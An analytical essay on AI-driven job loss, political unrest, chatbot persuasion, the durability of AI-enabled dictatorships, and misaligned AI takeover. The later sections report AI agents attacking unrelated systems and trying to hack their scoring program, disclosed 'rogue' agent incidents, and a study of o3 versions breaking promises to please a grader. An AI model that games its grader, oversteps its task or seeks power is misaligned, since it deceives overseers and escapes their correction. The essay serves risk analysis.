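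Call centres should be among the first workplaces to shrink, because chatbots can answer customers' questions. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* estimates that worldwide employment in call centres is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after never doing so in the previous 62. Half of the call-centre workers in middle-income countries who leave for other jobs move into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only about one in nine gets better-paid work in areas such as software or technical support.

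Employers can achieve a decline of roughly 2% a year by not replacing people who leave. The decline also isn't happening everywhere. The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). That industry includes much besides call centres, which explains part of the difference. But Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, reports that overseas call centres are growing too, and quotes the economist Torsten Slok saying AI is fuelling the expansion. Companies may be cutting call centre jobs in rich countries by both using chatbots and moving work abroad, and Revelio's totals don't show how much each contributes.

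In the United States, unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations whose tasks AI can do than in others, especially among the young. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) followed individual workers into and out of unemployment and found that those in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but aren't losing jobs any faster than before.

Payroll records show a similar pattern. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Experienced workers' employment held steady. They revised the paper in August 2026 with data up to June. Leng Mou (2026), writing for the Chinese site Huxiu, reported that on a simpler measure the gap for young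 workers had grown from 15% to 19% in a year.

That 19% is a gap between two groups of young people, so it doesn't mean 19% of them lost their jobs to AI. Leng also lists several of the researchers' own caveats. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it began before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in their payroll data than in some national surveys.

Danish records come closer to isolating AI's effect because they show which firms use it. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, compared each firm's employment with its earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at firms that had started using AI in 2023 was 11% lower, relative to that trend, than at other firms. The gap came entirely from reduced hiring, not layoffs, at firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff. These firms employ too few people for the effect to show up in national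 employment.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, however, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found that unemployment among new American graduates didn't jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, although AI was much more widely used by then. It also didn't rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. These results held even when they counted people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. The findings count strongly against a general collapse in graduate employment, but they are compatible with a shortage of openings in particular occupations, since graduates may take other jobs.

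Researchers also disagree about wages. Bonin and colleagues found that AI hadn't affected pay, but *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) found that real wage growth was 6.7% lower after 2023 in the American occupations where people use AI most, with no detectable effect on employment. I would give more weight to the Danish records because Edlich and Slok work for an investment firm and compare only 321 occupations. However, Danish wage bargaining may make pay less flexible.

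About 3% of the 1,250 American workers YouGov surveyed in mid-2026 said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% credited AI with a promotion, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). If 3% is right for the whole workforce, about five million people have lost a job to AI. American employers lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so AI would account for perhaps one in 15 layoffs and dismissals since 2023. These figures leave out jobs that employers never advertised because of AI.

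This kind of loss may be less likely to start a riot. The labourers of 1830 knew which farmer owned the threshing machine, whereas a graduate who gets no reply to a job application can't tell whether the employer bought AI, moved the work abroad or preferred someone else. But young people with degrees and no suitable job are the people Turchin expects to turn against the system.

### From industrial robots to office work

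Economists have already linked industrial robots to voting. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen, in *Political Machinery* (2018), found that Donald Trump gained more support in 2016 in parts of the United States where employers had installed more robots. They estimated that he would have lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and so the election, if robot use had not grown in the preceding years. His combined margin in those states was under 80,000 votes, so even a small effect could have changed the result. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found in 2021 that workers in western Europe who were more vulnerable to robots were more likely to support the radical right.

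In both places, robots changed how people voted but did not lead directly to a seizure of power. Robots spread over decades and mainly affected factory towns. The people they displaced didn't necessarily blame them. In *Misattributed Blame?* (2022), Nicole Wu found that American workers at risk from automation were more inclined to oppose trade and immigration. Polls about anger at AI could therefore miss much of the anger it causes.

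In an interview with Gultasli (*Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*), the political scientist Jason Anastasopoulos argues that AI threatens "intellectual work and highly skilled labor", whereas earlier machines mostly threatened manual work. He therefore expects AI to mobilise different people, and populist movements might gain professionals who used to have little reason to join them. If he is right, more of the discontented will know how to run a campaign, bring a lawsuit or write for a newspaper.

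Anastasopoulos also describes how governments might add to the anger by automating their own offices. An AI system that decides cases from past averages will do badly with people whose circumstances are unusual, and they may lose faith in a state where no person will listen to them. Voters who dislike bureaucrats may also demand cuts, which gives governments a reason to automate further. Automation could leave fewer officials who might refuse a future usurper's orders.

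His claim about skilled workers is still a forecast. So far, young workers have had the most trouble, while experienced professionals have mostly kept their jobs. Skilled workers may also have more to lose from disorder than farm labourers did, and more faith that they can get what they want through elections. If large numbers of lawyers and programmers were out of work for years, we would learn which of these matters more.

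### Whether fear of AI weakens democracy

People may turn against a political system because of what they expect AI to do, before they have lost anything. An August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 71% of Americans worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. That is more than 20 times the share of workers who say they have lost a job to AI.

Christoph Fuchs, Armin Granulo and Andreas Raff have studied whether the fear that AI will destroy jobs affects trust in democracy. In survey data from more than 37,000 people across 38 European countries, those who thought AI destroyed more jobs than it created were less satisfied with democracy. Because people who are already unhappy with politics may be gloomier about technology too, the researchers also ran experiments with about 1,200 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Some participants read that AI would replace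 workers, and others read that it would create jobs. Those who read about replacement then trusted democracy less.

The experiments are good evidence that the fear itself can cause distrust, but they measured people's answers only minutes after they read a text, and an opinion that changes so quickly may change back. A person can also be dissatisfied with democracy and still reject a coup. In an earlier experiment, *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022), Baobao Zhang told Americans about the threat of automation, which made them more worried about it but didn't change their views on policy. Fear of AI seems able to lower people's opinion of the political system without giving them a clear idea of what they want instead.

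### Protest and the 2026 midterms

The backlash in the United States is already large. In 2025, half of Americans told Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Many have organised against data centres, which they blame for higher electricity bills, noise and heavy use of water. Local opposition helped to block or delay $98 billion of projects in three months of 2025, according to Data Center Watch, which tracks these campaigns.

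On 15 September 2026, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, organised the event. Botvinick thinks their speeches expressed the midterm campaign's theme of corrupt oligarchs especially clearly. AI companies and investors also spent heavily on the elections. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include OpenAI's president, began with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that wanted stricter rules.

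An alliance between Sanders and Bannon might win enough votes in Congress to pass a law that neither party could pass alone, which is how Boix expects democracies to absorb a shock. But it might also make voters more willing to accept a leader who promises to deal with the oligarchs by ignoring Congress and the courts.

Most opponents of AI have used lawful means such as planning hearings, lawsuits and elections. Some have broken the law, and one protester has gone to jail for blocking OpenAI. There has also been some violence. In April 2026 someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. That same month, police arrested a man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

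These were serious crimes, but the Swing riots involved more than 3,000 incidents in a country with a small fraction of the population of the United States today. Isolated attackers can't bring down a government, but they can give it an excuse for emergency measures, as a single arsonist did in Berlin in 1933.

### How well chatbots persuade

AI could also unsettle politics by changing what people believe. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reports the largest experiments so far, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models that tried to change their minds. Combining the most effective methods moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more effective, while tailoring arguments to the individual added little.

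The most persuasive models made many factual claims and were less accurate. In the most persuasive condition, about 30% of the claims were wrong. Much of the persuasive effect faded within a month, but more than a third remained.

People's views on a single issue are easier to change than their choice of candidate. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change candidate preference. In the 2024 US presidential race, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland in 2025, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The American effect was several times larger than that of typical campaign advertisements in earlier elections.

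All these participants had agreed to take part in a study, and most voters would not choose to argue with a campaign's chatbot. In the closest thing to a field test, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on a Reddit forum in 2025. They reported in a draft that these comments changed users' minds at least three times as often as human comments did. But people go to that forum to have their views challenged, and the researchers decided not to publish after an outcry over the deception.

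Voters already ask chatbots questions, so a company that owned a popular one wouldn't have to find an audience. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues estimated that about 13% of eligible British voters had used AI to look up political information before the 2024 election. If a biased chatbot had changed one in 20 of those people's votes, it would have moved 0.65% of all votes. That could decide a close race but wouldn't have changed which party won in 2024. The figure would grow as more people relied on chatbots, unless they noticed the bias and switched to another chatbot.

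Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. In experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found in 2024 that talking to an AI system reduced the belief by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Whether AI makes the public easier or harder to govern may therefore depend mainly on what its owners want it to do, as was the case with radio. So far there is no good evidence that persuasion by chatbots has changed the result of a national election.

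### What to watch for

The next few years could separate the upheaval view from its rivals on several points.

| Subject | Would support the upheaval view | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Experienced workers in many occupations lose jobs within a year or two and can't find others | Hiring stays slow, but most young people move into other work |
| Government | Legislatures deadlock over relief, and leaders act by decree | Legislatures pass new taxes, benefits or limits on AI |
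| Unrest | Riots and political violence are most common where AI has displaced most workers | Unrest is no more common in those places than elsewhere |
| Power | Leaders or officers cite disorder over AI when they break the constitution | Angry voters replace governments at elections |

Researchers could test the row on unrest by comparing many places within one country, as Caprettini and Voth did for threshing machines. They should also expect a delay, since far-right parties gained most in the 1930s after several bad years in a row. One calm year after a wave of layoffs would therefore be weak evidence that layoffs don't cause unrest.

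If a president used AI to take power in a country with low unemployment and little unrest, that would support the capability view instead. If workers' share of income kept falling while strikes and protests became rarer, that would strengthen the disempowerment view.

For a long time, the absence of a seizure of power will be very weak evidence that AI has not made one more likely. Suppose 40 rich democracies each have a 0.2% chance of one in any year, and AI doubles that to 0.4%. The chance of seeing none over five years would fall only from about 67% to about 45%. Layoffs, relief laws and emergency decrees are common enough that a change in how often they happen would be detectable much sooner.

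## Whether a government seized with AI could last indefinitely

If someone used AI to seize a state, the seizure would be an existential catastrophe only if nobody could undo it. No government so far has been permanent, so anyone who expects such a government to last indefinitely has to explain how AI would remove the usual ways that dictatorships end.

### How autocrats lose power

The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, studied autocratic leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and was able to determine how 303 of them fell.

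| How the leader fell | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders removed the leader | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The count leaves out leaders who died naturally or handed over power under their regime's rules. The insiders were ministers, generals and party colleagues, such as Leonid Brezhnev, who replaced Nikita Khrushchev as Soviet leader in 1964.

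A regime can outlast its leader, as Soviet rule survived Khrushchev's fall, so changes of leader and changes of regime need separate counts. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, define a regime by the formal and informal rules that determine which group leaders come from and who influences their policies. They identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. Leaders lasted about seven years on average before being ousted, and regimes lasted about twice as long. Only about 45% of leadership changes ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter brought democracy, because one autocracy often replaced another.

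Some kinds of regime lasted much longer than others. Military regimes had about a 13% chance of collapsing in any year, and monarchies about 2%. If the yearly risk r stays constant, the chance of surviving n years is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

At those rates, half of military regimes would be gone after five years and half of monarchies after 34. A monarchy's chance of lasting 1,000 years would be about two in a billion. For an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, a regime's risk of ending would have to average about 0.007% a year, nearly 300 times lower than a monarchy's.

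AI would also have to remove nearly every danger to leaders, not only the most common one. Combining Svolik's shares with the seven-year average gives rough estimates. If AI stopped insiders from removing leaders but changed nothing else, leaders would last about 22 years on average, ignoring old age. If foreign intervention were the only danger left, they would last about 130 years.

However, absolute permanence may be too strict a test. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that humanity could lose most of the expected value of its future under a worldwide tyranny, even if there remained a very small chance of a successful revolution.

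Tyranny could also last indefinitely even if no single regime did. Iran had one autocratic regime from 1925 to 1979 and a different one afterwards. If each new usurper took over the last one's AI systems, rulers could keep falling without ordinary people ever regaining power. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) notes that once a government has connected a facial-recognition network to its national identity records, the network is hard to remove, whoever is in power.

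### Insiders and heirs

Svolik explains that insiders are dangerous to dictators because no court in a dictatorship can enforce an agreement to share power, so a dictator's allies can protect their share only by threatening to overthrow him. A dictator who repeatedly gets away with taking more power may eventually become too strong for them to overthrow. Rulers who reach that point rarely fall to insiders. A foreign army removed Saddam Hussein, an uprising removed Muammar Gaddafi, and Joseph Stalin died of a stroke.

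A usurper with AI soldiers and officials might reach this position without years of purges. But until AI systems can maintain themselves, somebody has to update them and control their passwords. The insiders who could threaten the ruler might then be a dozen engineers instead of hundreds of officers. The ruler could watch a dozen people more closely, but any one of them might be able to redirect the whole army.

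Such a ruler would also have strong reasons never to give up power voluntarily. Geddes and colleagues call a dictatorship personalist when one person controls policy and appointments. Of the leaders who lost power in personalist dictatorships, 69% were exiled, imprisoned or killed, compared with 37% in regimes run by a dominant party.

Even the most secure dictator eventually dies, but the regime has usually survived. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87% of cases the regime remained intact through the following year, according to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016). Good Authority reports that coups took place in 6% of the years in which a dictator died in office, compared with 32% of the years in which an autocrat left in another way. Personalist regimes are the most vulnerable to a leader's death, but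 a researcher interviewed in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) said that even these survive it about 80% of the time.

A government is much more likely to survive one succession than a long series of them. If each succession had an 87% chance of going smoothly, the chance that all of them would is about 25% for ten successions and 0.1% for 50. An heir may also want something different from what his predecessor wanted. Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos to succeed him in Spain and had him swear loyalty to the regime's principles. Franco died in November 1975, and Spain held free elections in June 1977.

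MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how AI might help a regime last indefinitely. A ruler could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing the state's AI workforce with fresh copies of it. They compare this to constitutions and scriptures, which have helped institutions last for centuries because people can copy them unchanged. Later readers can still reinterpret a text, as Luther did with the Bible, but a stored AI model could also preserve the founder's interpretation.

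*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the fullest case that such a government could last indefinitely. They argue that institutions run by AI systems as capable as people could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Computers can store a description of those goals in several places, compare the copies and repair any that differ. If each copy independently has a one in 1,000 chance of damage in a year, the chance that most of them are damaged in the same year is about three in a million with three copies and about one in 100 million with five. The institution could keep the AI systems' goals from drifting as they learn by restarting them from a stored version or having that version judge their decisions.

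This depends on several assumptions:

- Developers can give AI systems goals that still work as intended in situations nobody foresaw.
- AI systems and robots can run everything the state needs, including power stations and chip factories.
- Whoever holds power wants to fix the state's goals permanently, and does so before losing power.
- No outside force is strong enough to destroy the institution.

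The third assumption is easy to overlook. A living ruler may prefer an army that obeys new orders to one that follows a fixed plan, but an army that obeys any new order will also obey an heir who wants reform. To make a regime permanent, its founder might have to give up some control over it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that lock-in would be technically feasible, not that it is likely. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case that this century could decide humanity's future. He had relied partly on informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote the longer paper with Finnveden and Shulman.

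### Protest and surveillance

In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally in Bucharest, and the crowd of about 100,000 turned against him. Protests spread across the country, and the army refused to go on using force. Soldiers arrested him within three days and soon executed him. AI could prevent such an overthrow by giving the ruler an army that never refuses orders or by finding the organisers before a crowd forms.

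The best evidence on surveillance comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared records of local unrest with contracts for facial-recognition AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its police and other security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more of this AI in the next quarter. Officials might have been buying more in troubled areas anyway, so the study used local weather to isolate unrest that happened partly by chance. The estimate then rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

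They also tested whether the AI worked by measuring how much unrest rose when the weather favoured it. Simply comparing places with more and less AI would be misleading, because agencies buy it where they expect trouble. An extra standard deviation of AI that the agencies already had cut the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. AI combined with high-resolution cameras cut it by at least half, while cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by other government departments made no clear difference either, which suggests that the reduction came from policing and not from better local government in general.

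The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and it measures how unrest responds to the weather, not the total amount of unrest. Beraja and colleagues say they don't think AI has been the main reason for China's political stability so far. Two of their other findings may matter more in the long run. A year after buying the AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. And within two years of winning a contract that followed local unrest, AI companies were producing about 49% more software, much of it for commercial customers, so repression was helping to pay for better AI.

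People in China have kept protesting as surveillance has increased, and the China Dissent Monitor, cited by Carrozza and colleagues, has recorded a growing number of incidents. This doesn't contradict Beraja and colleagues, because surveillance may prevent some protests while unpaid wages and lost land cause others. Most local protests don't threaten the government. In 2022, protests against Covid lockdowns led some people to criticise the central leadership openly. The government dropped most of its Covid restrictions that December, and the Communist Party stayed in power.

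Figures from the Carnegie Endowment suggest that digital repression is spreading worldwide, but they don't isolate the effect of AI. Feldstein and Joshi report that 91 countries had above-average digital repression in 2025, up from 86 in 2021. It is unclear whether the 91 were compared with the 2021 average or the higher 2025 average. If it was the 2025 average, the rise in the count would not by itself show that repression had increased. For example, if four countries' scores changed from 0, 0, 0 and 4 to 0, 0, 1 and 1, the number above average would rise from one to two even though total repression had halved.

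The change in the average score, from 0.12 to 0.16, is more informative but also hard to interpret. It probably comes from an index that Feldstein maintains. Carnegie Endowment's *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* combines eight ratings using factor analysis, a method that looks for a common pattern behind several measures. The ratings cover:

- filtering and shutdowns of the internet
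- shutdowns, censorship and monitoring of social media
- false information spread by governments and by parties
- arrests for political posts.

None of these ratings measures AI directly. Scores from factor analysis also have no natural unit, so the rise doesn't mean that repression grew by a third.

Many governments still rely on blunter methods. In 2026, during mass demonstrations and then American and Israeli military strikes, Iran imposed the longest nationwide internet shutdown that Freedom House has recorded (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026, *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure*). A government whose AI could reliably identify every organiser would have less need to disconnect the whole country.

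### Whether AI could weaken a dictator

Some researchers think AI could also make autocrats less secure. Feldstein and Joshi argue that the technologies governments use for repression also help people organise and expose corruption. Lawfare's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* makes a similar point about social media, which lets people show discontent and so encourages others to join them, but also helps dictators track opponents. The successes that Feldstein and Joshi cite, in Hungary, Nepal and Bangladesh, owed more to phones, social media and exposed corruption than to AI.

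This is a good reply for today's AI, because every government still depends on people who might change sides, but it would be much weaker if AI replaced those people. Exposing corruption works when voters, judges or soldiers can act on what they learn. Under a fully automated government, the public might know what its rulers were doing and have no way to stop them. Citizens would need their own AI, powerful enough to resist the state's, and a usurper who controlled the data centres could cut them off from it.

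Dictators also get bad information. The more people fear a ruler, the less he can tell who really supports him, a problem the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma. During China's Great Leap Forward, officials reported huge harvests that didn't exist, and the state took grain from villages that were already starving. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI could make such mistakes worse, because systems trained on an autocracy's distorted data would repeat the distortions and make them seem authoritative.

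Better AI could make a dictator less dependent on frightened officials for information, for example by measuring harvests from satellite images. It couldn't make him want to hear bad news, and a vain ruler might even train the AI to flatter him. But a misinformed government can still survive. China's Great Leap Forward famine killed tens of millions of people, and Mao Zedong remained the country's leader until he died in 1976. Distorted information is a reason to expect an AI dictatorship to make terrible decisions, but only a weak reason to expect it to fall.

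AI may also be an unreliable tool of repression. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that its weaknesses in this role are inherent. Today's systems make enough mistakes that a ruler who replaced most of his police and soldiers with them would be taking a serious risk.

More capable systems would probably make fewer everyday mistakes, but they could still all fail at once. Human soldiers differ, so a lie or a bribe that works on one may not work on the next. An army of identical AI systems could share one hidden flaw, and anyone who found it might be able to disable or capture them all. MacAskill and Moorhouse's method of preserving loyalty with fresh copies of one model would also preserve the flaw. The ruler could use several models to check each other, but they might disagree about whom to obey. And if the AI systems turned on the ruler, the dictatorship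 would end without ordinary people regaining power.

Of these replies, the danger of a shared flaw holds up best if AI becomes much more capable. But it depends on AI remaining hard to control, so research that made AI systems more secure and obedient would also help someone who had seized power to keep it.

### Rival states

A foreign army can also remove a dictator, as Tanzania's did to Idi Amin of Uganda in 1979. Foreign intervention accounts for only 16 of the 303 cases in Svolik's data, but it matters more when insiders and crowds can no longer remove a ruler.

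A dictatorship can be safe from invasion for a long time without dominating the world. The same family has ruled North Korea since 1948, and the country's nuclear weapons now help to deter an attack. But if one country were locked into tyranny while others stayed free, most of humanity's potential would remain. For an AI-enabled seizure to be an existential catastrophe, the usurper would have to control most of the world, or other countries would have to end up under similar rule.

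MacAskill and Moorhouse explain how one country could get that far ahead. If two economies both grow by 3% a year, the richer one stays the same number of times larger. They expect advanced AI to make growth itself accelerate, and in that case a small head start can become a huge advantage. In their illustration, an economy's size at time t is e^(t²), and country A is one unit of time ahead of country B. The ratio between them is then

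e^((t + 1)²) ÷ e^(t²) = e^(2t + 1).

Country A's economy is about 20 times larger than Country B's at t = 1, and about 150 times larger at t = 2. The leading country could also claim resources in space before anyone else could reach them. If it then became stronger than all other countries combined, no foreign army could remove its government.

No large economy is growing like this today. The calculation also assumes that country B can't steal or copy A's technology and does nothing as it falls behind. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves warn that a country in B's position might attack while it still could. Such a war might stop the usurper, but it could itself be a catastrophe.

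For now, the strongest argument against a government seized with AI lasting indefinitely is that rival states exist. Several countries have nuclear weapons, and none can safely conquer the others. This argument would still hold if AI became much stronger and several countries had it, but it would fail if one country got far enough ahead.

People might not stay free even if rival powers are evenly matched. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two countries could sign a treaty and verifiably program their automated armies to obey it, perhaps forever. Democracies could use such a treaty to prevent a war, but two dictators could also use one to guarantee each other's rule, and the agreement might outlast them both.

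## How this danger compares with misaligned AI

The argument that someone could use AI to seize power depends on AI systems doing what their operators want. Many researchers think the greater danger is that the systems will be misaligned and take control from everyone, including any would-be dictator.

### The argument for putting misalignment first

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out this argument as six premises about the years up to 2070. He gave each a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

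| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy and persuasion), make plans, and understand what power over people would let them do | 65% |
| Companies and governments have strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive enough to use | 40% |
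| Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so a capable AI system with the wrong goal has a reason to acquire them and to stop people from taking them back. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't work against the people cleaning it. The argument doesn't require the system to hate people, and Carlsmith doesn't assume that AI will improve in one sudden leap or that a single system will dominate the world.

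AI has improved so much since 2021 that his first two premises are now much more likely to be true. Setting both to 100% and keeping his numbers for the other four gives an overall probability of about 10%. Most of the remaining disagreement is about the third, fourth and fifth premises. Giving each of those three an 80% chance raises the overall probability to about 49%, while giving each a 10% chance lowers it to about 0.1%.

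Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a more urgent case in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. He is also concerned about an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the program that scored their work.

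The incident did little damage. Amodei worries that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months, by hijacking computers and running them as one network. He thinks that might cost hundreds of billions of dollars. This would be less than the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise, but Amodei expects the possible damage to keep growing. He sells AI, so he may gain from making it sound powerful, but he is also inviting governments to restrict his own company.

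### Evidence from agents and training runs

OpenAI has begun publishing cases in which its agents misbehaved. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first reports under the company's new disclosure framework, including one about an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient". A month later, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) described cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of the four as critical, but had taken months to discover them.

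The delay may be the most worrying part, because Carlsmith's fifth premise depends on people failing to notice and correct the problem in time. But we can't calculate a failure rate from a list of incidents, because it leaves out the far larger number of tasks that went well. And an agent that oversteps to finish a task isn't necessarily trying to gain lasting power.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, ran an experiment on what models learn to aim for. Developers now train models partly by having a grader score their work and reinforcing whatever scored well. A model trained this way could learn to do the task well or to please the grader. As long as the grader rewards the right things, watching the model doesn't reveal which it learned.

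Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured reward-seeking by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Then they gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

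They ran this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would earn a high score.

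These versions had no safety training, so they aren't the o3 that the public used, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. Seeking a high score is also different from seeking power. The result matters most for Carlsmith's third premise. A model that aims for high scores will do well on safety tests, and its developers may then trust it where nobody is grading it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists a related precondition for the danger, which is that some systems can detect whether they are in training or in use.

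### The case for the more neglected danger

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report, considers AI-enabled coups about as important as AI takeover and much more neglected. He points out that the two would unfold in almost the same way. In both, armies and governments hand work to AI systems whose real loyalties nobody can check, and those systems then act against the public. The difference is whether the systems pursue their own goals or a person's.

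The coup scenario also requires fewer new assumptions about machines. It doesn't depend on training producing a desire for power, because some people already have one. But a coup does require AI that reliably obeys the plotters, and plotters in the right position.

Someone who thinks misalignment is a bigger danger than coups may still do more good by working on coups, if fewer people are working on them. Suppose the risk from misalignment is three times as large, but ten times as many people are working on it. If the value of one more researcher is proportional to the risk divided by the number already working on it, that researcher would do about 3.3 times as much good on coups. This calculation leaves out how much either group can achieve, and some work, such as checking models for hidden goals, reduces both risks.

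### A simple model of the two risks

Some algebra helps to show what the comparison depends on. If the speed of AI progress affects seizures of power only by making countries unstable, the chance of a seizure at a given speed is

P(unstable) × P(seizure if unstable) + P(stable) × P(seizure if stable).

Subtracting the slow case from the fast case gives the risk that speed adds:

[P(unstable if fast) − P(unstable if slow)] × [P(seizure if unstable) − P(seizure if stable)].

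These numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a fast transition has a 40% chance of making a country unstable and a slow one has a 20% chance, and that someone seizes power in 5% of unstable cases and 1% of stable ones. The chance of a seizure is then 2.6% in the fast transition and 1.8% in the slow one, a difference of 0.8 percentage points. If a quarter of seizures become permanent, speed raises the chance of permanent tyranny by 0.2 percentage points.

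Instability could also make an AI takeover more likely, because a government in crisis may stop checking the AI systems it uses. If instability raises the risk of takeover from 5% to 7%, the 20-point increase in the chance of instability adds 0.4 points to that risk, twice what it adds to the risk of permanent tyranny. So a person could accept that upheaval leads to coups and still conclude that the main reason to fear it is that it weakens oversight of AI.

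In this example, permanent tyranny becomes the larger of these two effects if more than half of seizures of power last, or if the share stays at a quarter but instability raises the chance of a seizure by more than eight percentage points instead of four. How strongly speed destabilizes countries doesn't affect which is larger, because it multiplies both.

The total risks are further apart. In the fast transition, an AI takeover has a 5.8% chance, about nine times the 0.65% chance of a permanent human dictatorship. Nearly all of the gap comes from assuming that misalignment is a 5% risk even in calm conditions. If the misalignment figures were a tenth as high and every seizure of power lasted, a permanent dictatorship would be more than four times as likely as an AI takeover.

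Rapid technological change can also be dangerous without causing political instability. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares very fast progress to a world in which technology advances at its usual pace but people are awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. They would have less time to understand each new system and would make worse decisions about it. Robert F. Kennedy wrote that he believed the United States would have taken a much riskier course in the Cuban missile crisis if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

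If this kind of haste added two percentage points to the chance of a seizure of power in both stable and unstable countries, speed would add 2.8 points in total, and instability would explain less than a third of that. Haste could raise the risk of misalignment in the same way, by leaving less time for testing. Upheaval might then contribute less to both dangers than the speed itself.

### What experts expect

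There are no past cases to estimate these inputs from, so people often ask experts. But experts disagree enormously, and few surveys cover both dangers in comparable terms.

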